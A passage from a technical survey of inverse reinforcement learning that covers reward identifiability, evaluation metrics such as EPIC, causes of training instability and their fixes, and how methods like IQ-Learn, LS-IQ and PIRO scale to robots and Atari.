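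A known deadline can substitute for a second environment in identifying the reward. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed reward that end after a known number of steps. The true reward depends only on where a step begins, so on the last step the driver chooses at random. Under the least-squares reward, the driver would still pick the "right" action 71 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with uncertain outcomes. They also show that if each action has only one possible outcome and the driver can stay in the starting state, the task needs to last only one step longer than it takes to reach the most distant state. On the two-state road, two steps are enough.

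### Choosing where to watch the expert

How much demonstrations reveal about the reward depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that have the same features but different layouts. Demonstrations in one grid lead to a reward that works in both, while demonstrations in the other leave an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a learner free to design any environment needs only a few to eliminate the ambiguity.

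Usually only certain environments are available, and each demonstration is hard to collect. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the environment for each new demonstration in turn. For each environment, they calculate how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly. They then request a demonstration in the environment where the policy is most sensitive to the changes in reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the method starts by collecting demonstrations from each environment in turn.

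The tests used random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training environments and was then evaluated in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss of true reward in any new environment, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two training environments, while in the "uneven" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

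| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments, without the initial cycle | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Choosing environments, with the initial cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing environments helped mainly when the set was uneven. In the even sets, the method chose each environment about equally often anyway. The last two rows count against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than copied actions did. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations in the training environments can reduce only part of the loss in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals.

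In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which reveals that all the reachable cells have the same reward. All these results come from small problems with a separate reward for every state and action. The method also has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem for each environment it uses. The paper leaves larger problems to future work.

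### Wrong assumptions about the expert

The identification results assume that the expert follows the model exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analyse what happens when the expert does not. Assuming the wrong discount factor γ is enough to distort the inferred preference. For example, a driver might choose between stopping at a café worth 1 and driving one step further to a café worth 1.5. If the driver's γ is 0.5, they stop at the nearer café, because the further one is worth only 0.75 after discounting. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 would conclude that the further café is worth at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

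Cao and colleagues find a related error in many methods. They argue that the original maximum-entropy formula for whole trajectories implies a short-sighted expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(r), as if every state had the same future value. The recovered reward is then the log-probability of the expert's actions plus a constant.

As with inverse Q-learning, a good fit does not show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that under a wrong model the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. A second environment offers a partial check. If the two environments differ enough to determine a reward, either a single reward, up to a constant, fits both or no reward does. If none does, the preferences or the model must be wrong. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees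 still hold when the expert is slightly suboptimal, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

### Training a fresh agent

The most common test is to freeze the finished reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. This can expose a reward that worked only with a particular solver. On the two-state road, the weak solver's reward of 2 looked right during training, but a properly trained agent given that reward errs half as often as the expert. Scores from the policy trained alongside the reward don't provide this check. Chen, Zou and colleagues report a score of 5,967 on a four-legged robot, against the expert's 5,926, as evidence of both imitation and reward recovery. That score comes from the policy trained alongside the reward, so it is mainly evidence of imitation.

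A failure in this test may also come from the new agent itself. Without the score of the same agent trained on the true reward, it is hard to tell how much of a shortfall comes from the recovered reward.

Passing the test in the same environment proves little about the reward itself. The log-probability of the expert's actions, used as a reward, and the tailgating reward from the first section would both pass, because they rank policies in that environment the same way the true reward does.

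Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the loop-free method, replaced this test with a less demanding one for their block-pushing and pen-turning tasks. They used each reward to sort equal numbers of good and bad trajectories. On block-pushing, the reward from an offline maximum-likelihood method got 43 per cent right, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A high score is less informative than a low one, because a reward can separate good trajectories from bad ones without showing which of two actions is better partway through.

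### Measuring lost reward

If the expert is artificial and its true reward is known, a tester can compute the expected value difference, which Kalweit and colleagues measured in Objectworld. This is the amount of true reward lost by acting on the recovered reward instead. Harmless differences between the two rewards, such as scale and shaping, don't affect the measure, but neither do harmful differences that leave behaviour in the test environment unchanged.

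The three-lane expert would be optimal if both outer lanes had a reward of 1 and the middle lane 0. Under that reward, the expert earns a total of 5. The exact solver's weights, (0.88, 0.53), produce a car that always stays in the left lane, and the failed DQN's weights, (0.6, 1.8), produce one that always stays in the right lane. Each car also earns 5, so both sets of weights have an expected value difference of zero, and the test would not detect that the DQN's weights reverse the lane preference.

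The measure also averages over starting states and the states the agent reaches from them, so a serious error in a rare situation barely affects it. Villin and colleagues reduce the first problem by taking the worst result across many environments.

### Correlation with the true reward

The two rewards can also be compared directly, one state and action at a time, without going through a policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for nine methods on six simulated tasks. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two rewards is to a straight line, and the rank correlation measures only whether they order the samples the same way. The table gives averages over the six tasks for five of the methods.

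| Method | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free method | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial (AIRL) | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Maximum likelihood, offline version | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The loop-free method had the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six tasks. IQ-Learn's correlations ranged from 0.34 in the kitchen to 0.65 in the large maze. This seems to contradict Garg and colleagues, who reported correlations of 0.99 for CartPole and Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for the running robot Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the Atari game Pong.

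The two comparisons use different tasks and, at least in part, measure different quantities. For Hopper, Garg and colleagues compared total rewards over whole episodes. Shaping terms and random errors in single steps largely cancel in a total, so totals correlate much more easily than single-step rewards. CartPole's true reward is 1 at every step, so a correlation between single-step rewards is undefined, and the 0.99 must also refer to totals. Any reward function that gives a fixed positive amount per step would score a perfect 1 on those totals. On Hopper totals, GAIL reached 0.90 and SQIL, which doesn't try to recover a reward, reached 0.72. The 2026 comparison is therefore the better evidence about IQ-Learn's rewards for individual actions, though the people who ran it were promoting a rival method.

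Neither set of figures shows how much of the error matters. If the test samples each lane equally, the failed DQN's weights have a correlation of 0.76 with the true lane rewards. That is almost as high as the loop-free method's average, even though the DQN's weights assign a much higher reward to one of two equally good lanes.

Correlation also stays the same when a constant is added to every reward, but the best policy is only sure to stay the same if the task never ends. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, or −2 in mud, until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 3 to every reward changes these to 2 and 1. The correlation between the old and new rewards is 1, but the best policy is now to stay in the maze forever.

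### Removing the shaping first

Raw correlation also has the opposite fault of penalising shaping that doesn't affect behaviour. On the two-state road, the least-squares reward reproduces the expert's driving exactly, but its correlation with the true reward is 0. A method's score can therefore depend on which of many equivalent rewards it happens to return.

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. For a reward that depends on the state and action, it adds γ times the average reward over the actions in the next state, then subtracts the average reward over the actions in the current state and γ times the overall average reward. For staying on open road under the true reward, this gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The table shows the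 same calculation for the three rewards from earlier sections.

| State and action | True reward | Least squares | Shaped (tailgating) | All three in standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, keep lane | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Open, change lane | 1 | −0.45 | 5.5 | −0.45 |
| Blocked, keep lane | 0 | −0.45 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Blocked, change lane | 0 | 0.45 | −5 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with true reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

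EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. All three rewards here are at distance 0 from each other.

That result holds only for transitions that occur on the old road. In standard form, the true reward depends on where the car ends up, while the least-squares reward depends on which action it took. On the old road the two rewards always agree. On the wider road, changing lanes from open road leads to more open road, and the standard forms give 0.45 and −0.45 for the same step. If the tester compares every combination of state, action and next state, including those the old road doesn't allow, the correlation drops to 0. The choice of transitions determines whether EPIC measures equivalence in one environment or in many. However, a reward network's outputs for impossible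 transitions may be meaningless, because it was never trained on them.

### Changing the transitions

Training agents in altered environments directly tests whether the recovered reward transfers, but the result depends on what changes. Starting more drives behind a slow car would not test for shaping, because every action still leads where it did before. When Villin and colleagues built sets of environments that all gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well, including those that only copied actions. The test is more demanding when familiar actions lead to new places, as in the maze with moved walls. Even then, success shows only that the reward transfers under the changes tested.

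With human experts, nobody knows the true reward, so a tester cannot compute value differences, correlations or EPIC distances from it. The tester can still use the recovered reward to predict what the same people will do after their environment changes, and then watch them. On the wider road, drivers would keep their lane 50 per cent of the time under the true reward and 71 per cent under the least-squares reward, so a few hundred observed choices would be enough to reject one of them.

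## Why training becomes unstable and what steadies it

Training has to settle on a reward before anyone can test it, and often training doesn't settle. The learner's score climbs and then collapses, swings between good and bad, or stays flat for no visible reason. A Q-network can cause this even when the reward is fixed, and inverse reinforcement learning adds further causes because its reward changes during training. The score curve alone is rarely enough to distinguish these causes, so most of the checks below also need a second curve.

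### Q-values that feed on themselves

In the first section, a network whose value for the next state was always twice its value for the present one kept raising its own target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains why this doesn't always happen. If the data contain each state as often as the current policy visits it, updates in the second state pull the shared weight back down, and training converges. But a replay buffer may hold many records of the first state and too few of the second to counteract the rise. A DQN combines all three parts of the "deadly triad": function approximation (one set of weights for many states), bootstrapping (training towards the network's own predictions) and data from other policies. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the lack of a fixed objective as the root cause, since the targets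 move with the weights and so no single quantity has to fall from one update to the next.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. Rewards never exceeded 1 in size and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted the runs in which an estimate exceeded that limit. Plain Q-learning without a target network did so in 61 per cent of runs. Adding a target network and a correction for overestimation reduced this to about 10 per cent. It also helped to include more observed rewards in the target before using a predicted value. With ten rewards, the prediction is multiplied by γ¹⁰ instead of γ, and the rate for plain Q-learning fell from 94 per cent with one-step targets to 21 per cent. Estimates often passed a million and then came back below 100, and none grew without bound. Runs that crossed the limit mostly scored badly,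 but some with estimates around 1,000 played well, presumably because the estimates still put the actions in roughly the right order.

The same limit works as a check in inverse reinforcement learning, with two adjustments. First, a soft Q-function includes an entropy bonus of up to log n per step for n actions, so the limit becomes (largest reward + log n)/(1 − γ). On the two-state road this is 16.9. The correct soft value for open road, 13.4, is above the ordinary limit of 10 and would look like divergence if checked against it. Second, the limit changes with the reward. In the three-lane example, where γ is 0.8, the ordinary limit is 15 under the weights (3, 2) and 10 under (0, 2). Plotting the largest Q-value divided by the current limit is therefore better than plotting the Q-value itself.

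Rapid early growth in Q-values can signal divergence long before a run crosses any limit. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained soft actor-critic with very wide Q-networks and several updates per environment step, which makes divergence common. They compared pairs of runs by how fast the Q-values grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. Among the pairs they could compare, the run with faster growth diverged first 78 per cent of the time on one walking robot and 98 per cent on another. The share of inactive units in the network, which many researchers watch as a warning sign, predicted divergence no better than chance. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, prevented divergence in all 32 runs on the first robot, while 17 of 32 runs without it diverged, but it also lowered the typical score. Networks of ordinary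 size kept their Q-values bounded on that robot even with 16 updates per step, though in a shorter test, so a smaller network is worth trying first.

### Overestimation

Q-values can also be too high without diverging. The maximum in the DQN's target biases them upward even when the agent has a simulator, though the bias is worse in the batch setting. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate the effect for equally good actions. If there are three and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the largest is on average 0.5 too high. With γ at 0.9, the target is then 0.45 too high, and if the same happens at every later step, the excess adds up to 4.5. The policy would be unchanged if the excess were equal everywhere, but in practice it varies between states and actions, so the agent prefers the ones with the largest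 errors.

One can detect overestimation by running the current policy and comparing the discounted reward it collects with the network's prediction. On several Atari games, DQN's predictions ended far above the actual returns, and in two extreme cases the score dropped as the estimates rose sharply.

Double DQN, the remedy in the 2015 paper, lets the main network choose the next action and the target network evaluate it. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, the target network gives them 12 and 9, and the main network gives them 10 and 11. DQN uses the target network's highest value, 12. Double DQN picks the second action, which the main network rates higher, and uses the target network's value for it, 9. These errors would average out if they were independent between the two networks, but the target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning*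 (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trains two Q-functions, each evaluating the other's choices. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 Atari games, but took 11 per cent longer to run.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a form of overestimation that the limit on Q-values does not prevent. Suppose changing lanes earns a reward of 1, but only once. Raising the value of that action also raises it in the next state, because the network represents the two states similarly. That action then has the highest value there too, so the target grows as if the car could earn the reward at every step. The value approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the largest the limit allows, while the true value may be 1, and the error shows up only when Q-values are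 compared with actual returns.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

When the projection algorithm changes the weights from (3, 2) to (0, 2), the reward for a left-lane step, with features (1, 0), drops from 3 to 0, but steps already in the buffer keep the old reward. The buffer is full of these steps because the previous policy always drove on the left. Right-lane steps are worth 2 under both weight vectors. If a fraction p of the stored left-lane steps have the old reward, the DQN learns an average reward of 3p for that lane. It then values staying left at 15p and staying right at 10, so the car keeps left until steps with the new reward make up a third of the left-lane steps in the buffer.

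The outer loop then stalls. The solver returns the left-lane policy again, at (5, 0), but the running mixture at (3, 0) is already the closest point to the expert on the line between the mixture and that policy. The mixture doesn't move, so the weights don't change and the distance to the expert stays at 2. The DQN's loss can still look normal, because the network fits the labels it was given.

The remedy is to store features and compute rewards from the current weights. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns rewards from human feedback, relabels all of the agent's past experience after every reward update, which greatly improved performance. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead recomputes rewards for each batch when the program draws it. This usually takes less computation when the reward changes often. A round of 3,000 updates with batches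 of 32 needs 96,000 reward calculations, while relabelling a buffer of a million transitions needs a million. In either case, a quick check is to recompute the rewards of a few hundred stored steps and compare them with the labels in use.

### Restarting the network or continuing

Relabelling corrects the rewards but not the Q-network, which still holds values learned from the old rewards. The program can continue training the old network or start a new one, whose first outputs are usually near zero. In the three-lane example, the best total reward is 15 under the first weights, 10 under the second and 4.4 under the third, (0.88, 0.53). At the first change of weights, the old network starts 5 too high and a new one 10 too low, so continuing is better. At the second change, the old network starts 5.6 too high and a new one 4.4 too low, so the new one starts closer.

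The old values go out of date partly because the projection algorithm's weights shrink as the match improves. Dividing each weight vector by its length leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the three totals 4.16, 5 and 4.28. The old network then starts within 0.84 of the right value each time. This rescaling doesn't suit soft methods, where the size of the reward determines how randomly the agent acts.

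A network that has had many updates on early data can also be a bad starting point, because it may fit new targets poorly. Researchers call this primacy bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that periodic resets counter it but may throw away useful structure. Shrink-and-perturb is a compromise that pulls the weights towards zero and adds noise. In Bu and colleagues' tests on a running robot, with 16 updates per step, training with periodic resets ended ahead in all six paired runs. The reward was fixed in those tests, so they show that old networks can hold training back, but not how often to reset one when the reward changes. A reset requires more computation but no new driving, because the relabelled buffer is still valid. Training a new network beside the old one for a single round and comparing their returns under the new reward can show whether a reset is worthwhile.

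### Reward and policy chasing each other

Methods that train a reward and a policy against each other can cycle if each is fully re-optimized against the latest version of the other. For example, the three-lane expert is at (3, 2), and the weights could be set by subtracting only the newest policy's values from the expert's. Always-left, at (5, 0), then gives weights of (−2, 2), so the next policy stays right. That policy, at (0, 5), gives weights of (3, −3), which send the car left again, and the cycle repeats forever. The projection algorithm avoids this by comparing the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far.

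In adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL, the reward comes from a classifier. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies this approach to language models, warns that a classifier updated only once per policy update falls behind the policy. The reward is then noisy, and the policy can exploit the classifier's mistakes. The paper's remedies are to train the classifier on stored examples from earlier rounds, update it several times per policy update and clip extreme rewards. The classifier can also overfit when its inputs are images.

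The reward can move too slowly as well as too fast, so more reward updates can help in some cases, while in others it can help to slow the reward down, as Zeng and colleagues recommend, with smaller steps in longer runs. Freezing the reward and training the policy further helps to tell which problem is present. If the learner's behaviour settles close to the expert's, the reward was moving too fast. If the learner collects more and more of the frozen reward while behaving less like the expert, it is exploiting errors that further reward updates should correct.

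If the score still swings with the reward frozen, something other than reward updates is causing it. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a method whose performance alternates between nearly optimal and mediocre. It attributes this to a noisy learning signal and probably also to training a model of the environment at the same time.

### LS-IQ: limits for implicit rewards

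IQ-Learn's Q-values can also explode. Al-Hafez and colleagues trace this to the penalty on the implicit reward. In IQ-Learn's derivation, which penalises only the expert's steps, the best reward depends on how often the learner takes an action relative to the expert. Suppose the learner takes an action in 10 per cent of steps and the expert in 0.1 per cent. With c at ½, the reward is 1 − 100 = −99, and it has no lower limit as the expert's share goes to zero. If the penalty covers both sources equally, the best reward becomes

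r = (1/c) · (expert frequency − learner frequency) / (expert frequency + learner frequency)

This gives −1.96 in the example and can never go beyond −2 or 2.

Bounded rewards imply bounded Q-values. With rewards between −2 and 2 and γ = 0.99, every Q-value should lie within ±2/(1 − 0.99) = ±200. LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) clips the target network's outputs to this range, so a bad estimate cannot keep raising the targets. An entropy bonus would break these limits, so LS-IQ uses a separate network for it.

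LS-IQ also corrects the value of absorbing states, which represent the end of an episode. IQ-Learn values them at zero. A learner that earns −2 at every step then has an expected return of −200 if it keeps walking, but only −2 if it falls over and ends the episode, so it learns to fall. With positive rewards, it would instead learn to avoid ending the episode. LS-IQ treats the last reward as continuing forever, which makes the state after the learner's fall worth −200. In a test on a simulated humanoid, the robot learned to walk with both this correction and clipping. Without the correction, steps that led to a fall had average Q-values between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, the Q-values of other steps were about as low or lower. When Al-Hafez and colleagues removed clipping too, the Q-values exploded and the scores varied widely, although some runs still did reasonably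 well.

Ordinary Bellman updates don't settle the scale of Q on demonstrations that never reach an end, such as a recording of steady walking. LS-IQ therefore trains the Q-value of every expert step directly towards 200. This change helped most, but it has the weakest justification. Al-Hafez and colleagues admit that it alters the original problem and that their argument for it is intuitive. Also, if every demonstrated step has a value of 200, its implicit reward is 200 − 0.99 × 200 = 2, so the recovered reward doesn't distinguish the parts of the demonstration that mattered to the expert.

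LS-IQ matched or beat the other methods at imitating demonstrations on five simulated robots, given 1 to 25 demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest on robots that can fall and end the episode, as expected from the diagnosis. It did about as well when the demonstrations contained only states and a separate network inferred the actions.

### Limiting each change in the reward

Chen, Zou and colleagues base their guarantee of steady improvement on a limit to each change in the reward. The likelihood L(θ) compares the expert's total with the best total, including entropy, that any policy could get, so computing it for a new reward requires solving a new reinforcement-learning problem. Trust region reward optimization (TRRO) replaces it with a surrogate that keeps the policy for the old reward:

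S(θ) = expert's total under the new reward − old policy's total under the new reward

At the old reward, S and L have the same value and the same slope. At other rewards, S overestimates L because the old policy is no longer the best one. On the two-state road with an expert who never leaves the open lane, raising the reward for open road from 1 to 1.1 increases S by 0.260 and L by 0.252.

Their theorem limits this optimism. If no single reward changes by more than ε, then

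L(new) ≥ S(new) − C·ε

C = 2n/(1 − γ)² + [ (5 − γ)·n·R + (2 + γ − γ²)·n·log n ] / (1 − γ)⁴

Here n is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. TRRO picks the reward that maximises the right-hand side. Leaving the reward unchanged makes that side equal to the current likelihood, so its maximum is at least that high, and the likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

The bound is so loose that it never permits a step. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and γ at 0.9, C is about 111,374. On the road, the change of 0.1 would gain 0.26 and incur a penalty of more than 11,000. The penalty exceeds the gain in every problem. The expert's and the learner's discounted steps each add up to 1/(1 − γ), so S can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is always less than C·ε. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the reward stays the same, and the guarantee holds only because the reward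 never changes. Chen, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the procedure can get stuck. A penalty proportional to ε² would fit better, since S and L have the same slope at the old reward.

Proximal inverse reward optimization (PIRO), the practical version, replaces the theoretical penalty coefficient C with an adjustable one. It measures the overall change in reward on sampled steps. It raises the coefficient by 50% when the change is well above a target and lowers it when the change is well below. Between reward updates, soft actor-critic updates the policy, starting from the previous one. On CartPole, PIRO reached a final score of 313.6 with the adjustable coefficient and 19.1 with the theoretical C.

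PIRO's published settings list one reward step per round. As printed, that step starts from the old reward, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so it is just an ordinary likelihood gradient step. Either the experiments used different settings or something other than the penalty explains PIRO's advantage.

### Robots and meerkats

Chen, Zou and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve other methods on nine simulated robot tasks. Each method received one demonstration, or ten for the pen task. The table gives average scores over five runs for the eight tasks not reported in the previous section.

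| Task | Expert | PIRO | Best other method | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 (maximum likelihood) | 1,848 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 (maximum likelihood) | 3,023 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,536 (GAIL) | 3,425 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 (maximum likelihood) | 3,826 |
| Small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 11.9 (HyPE) | 3.9 |
| Medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 (IQ-Learn, tied) | 3.4 |
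| Large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 (AIRL) | 0.8 |
| Turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | 44 (plain imitation) | −752 |

PIRO scored highest on every task except Hopper, and its learning curves were mostly steadier than those of the other methods, although they fluctuated in the mazes. Some competing scores are suspiciously low. FILTER scored 0.3 on Half-Cheetah, yet Swamy and colleagues found that it learned quickly on similar robots, so the single demonstration and standardised training budget may not have suited it. Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood method is the fairest comparison because it has nearly the same structure as PIRO and takes about as long per round. PIRO's lead over it is modest on the walking robots and large in the mazes.

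The animal study used twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo. The state recorded which of ten zones an animal was in and how many others were near or far. The 25 actions were 15 behaviours and a move to each of the ten zones. Nobody knows a meerkat's reward, so Chen, Zou and colleagues compared how often real and simulated animals visited each zone. They report that PIRO had the lowest error, followed by AIRL and IQ-Learn. This supports PIRO as a model of where meerkats go, but it is weak evidence about what they want, because a table of how often they move between zones might match the visits equally well.

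### What an approximate solver does to the guarantee

The guarantee fails with an approximate solver, because the surrogate has the same slope as the likelihood only if the old policy is exactly optimal for the old reward. The weak solver from the previous section halves the gap between the two actions' Q-values. At the correct reward of 1, it picks the better action 61 per cent of the time, while the expert picks it 71 per cent of the time. The surrogate therefore rises as the reward increases towards 2. Each step in that direction makes the expert's behaviour less likely under the true optimal policy, even though the program's curves show steady improvement.

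Chen, Zou and colleagues accept that stability also depends on the policy optimiser. Smaller reward updates give a slow optimiser time to catch up, but they cannot correct one that is consistently wrong. A useful check is to occasionally hold the reward fixed, train the policy much longer than usual, and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Matching symptoms to causes

Several of these faults can occur together. It makes sense to check the stored rewards first, since that takes only minutes, and then to check the Q-network with the reward frozen, before changing how the reward is learned.

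| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values grow past the largest possible return | The Q-network is feeding on its own predictions | Divide the largest Q-value by the limit for the current reward | Target network, multi-step targets, fewer updates per step, smaller or normalised network |
| Q-values stay within the limit, but scores fall | Overestimation | Compare predicted values with actual discounted returns | Double DQN or two trained Q-functions |
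| Distance to the expert stays flat and the policy follows an earlier reward | Old rewards in the buffer | Recompute the rewards of a few hundred stored steps | Compute rewards when drawing each batch |
| The policy adapts more slowly after each reward change | Outdated values, or a network that no longer learns well | Train a new network beside the old one for a round | Rescale the weights, reset the network, or shrink and perturb it |
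| Scores swing between good and bad | Reward and policy are chasing each other | Freeze the reward and continue training the policy | Smaller reward steps, more policy updates, comparison with earlier policies |
| The learner collects more reward but looks less like the expert | The reward is lagging behind the policy | Freeze the reward and watch both curves | More reward updates, stored examples, clipped rewards |
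| The learner ends episodes early or avoids finishing | Wrong value for absorbing states | Compare Q-values of final steps with the rest | Value the end state as if its reward continued forever |
| Training curves improve, but the policy changes when trained for longer | The solver is too weak | Pause the reward and train much longer | A better solver or more policy updates per round |

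## How far the methods have scaled

Training is harder to stabilise when the input is an image. The usual Atari input is four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, while the input for a simulated humanoid robot is only 376 numbers. When Tucker, Gleave and Russell studied the problem in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), agents trained on the true score already beat humans on 70 per cent of Atari games, but no agent trained on a reward learned from demonstrations had reached human level on any.

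### Eight demonstrations of a racing game

Tucker and colleagues started from AIRL, which takes its reward from a classifier called the discriminator. They gave it networks suited to images and eight demonstrations from an agent trained on the true score. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, this baseline scored zero, the same as random play, while the agent that gave the demonstrations scored over 400.

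Besides large inputs, these methods must handle game rewards that change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Experts may also dodge an obstacle on either side. If the reward network scores left and right about equally, the learner may go a little way in each direction and hit the obstacle.

Tucker and colleagues made three changes. The first was to enlarge the discriminator's dataset with steps from earlier versions of the learner. AIRL normally trains the discriminator on the learner's latest steps, 1,024 in this case, and an equal number from the expert. With so few images, the discriminator can memorise the expert's frames, and its reward then gives the learner little information. To measure memorisation, they tested the discriminator on new drives by the same expert. Ideally it would reject half of them, but it rejected many more when the dataset was small.

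The second change was to normalise the reward after each discriminator update by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this, if rewards averaged 3 before an update and −1 after it, the learner's old value estimates would be far too high, even if the order of the actions hadn't changed. Scaling rewards doesn't change the best policy, but shifting them can when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, contrary to Tucker and colleagues' argument that neither does. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* avoids this problem by applying the same mean and standard deviation to the network's output and its target, which rescales the training loss but not the reward.

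The third change was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the frame from it. Ordinary autoencoders often fail to reproduce the ball, because leaving out a ball that covers, say, four of 7,056 pixels adds little to the average error. Simple games use few colours, so the new version assigns each pixel to a class, such as background or ball, and learns a typical brightness for each class. It trains on frames from random play, which need no expert. The reward network receives the compressed frames, while the policy still receives the full images.

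On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks with a paddle, the best versions came close to the expert, though results varied widely. The larger dataset helped most, and the autoencoder made no difference. On Enduro, the larger dataset was enough for the agent to score some points, with or without the autoencoder. The agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and its score stayed far below the expert's.

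The autoencoder reduced memorisation on Enduro. The discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 compressed frames than with about 16 times as many raw frames. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder substantially improved performance, but their scores suggest that the dataset contributed more. With eight demonstrations, performance was limited by how much the discriminator could learn from the expert's images without memorising them.

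They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. A DQN usually scores higher on Atari when the reward is known, but they expected it to be especially sensitive to a reward that changes after every discriminator update.

### Atari with a single Q-function

Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator, on 20 demonstrations per game. It matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL. It needed about 300,000 steps in each game, while Q-learning on the true score takes more than a million. GAIL was still playing almost at random after a million steps.

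A newer comparison shows how much of this success plain imitation can match. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of the games, again with 20 demonstrations. AVRIL and their own method, QVIRL, are Bayesian, meaning they estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
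|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

The highest possible score in Pong is 21, and 20 demonstrations are enough to play it well by plain imitation. Space Invaders is therefore a better test of IQ-Learn, which scored about a quarter more than plain imitation on that game.

QVIRL's network returns a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with numbers that determine how strongly the errors in different Q-values are correlated. QVIRL then uses the Bellman equation to convert these into a distribution over rewards, whose spread depends heavily on the correlation. Suppose an action's Q-value and the next state's value each have a standard deviation of 2, and γ is 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 2.7 if the two errors are independent, but only 0.2 if they are perfectly correlated.

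On 100 small random grids, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states. AVRIL's contained it in 52 per cent, because AVRIL does not account for uncertainty in the Q-function. Bajgar and colleagues did not repeat this check on Atari. QVIRL learns its uncertainty only from states in the training data, so they recommend adding states that the expert didn't visit.

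### Training a new agent on an Atari reward

These Atari scores all come from policies trained together with the reward or Q-function, not from new agents trained on the finished reward. In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) did train new agents on the finished reward, for six games.

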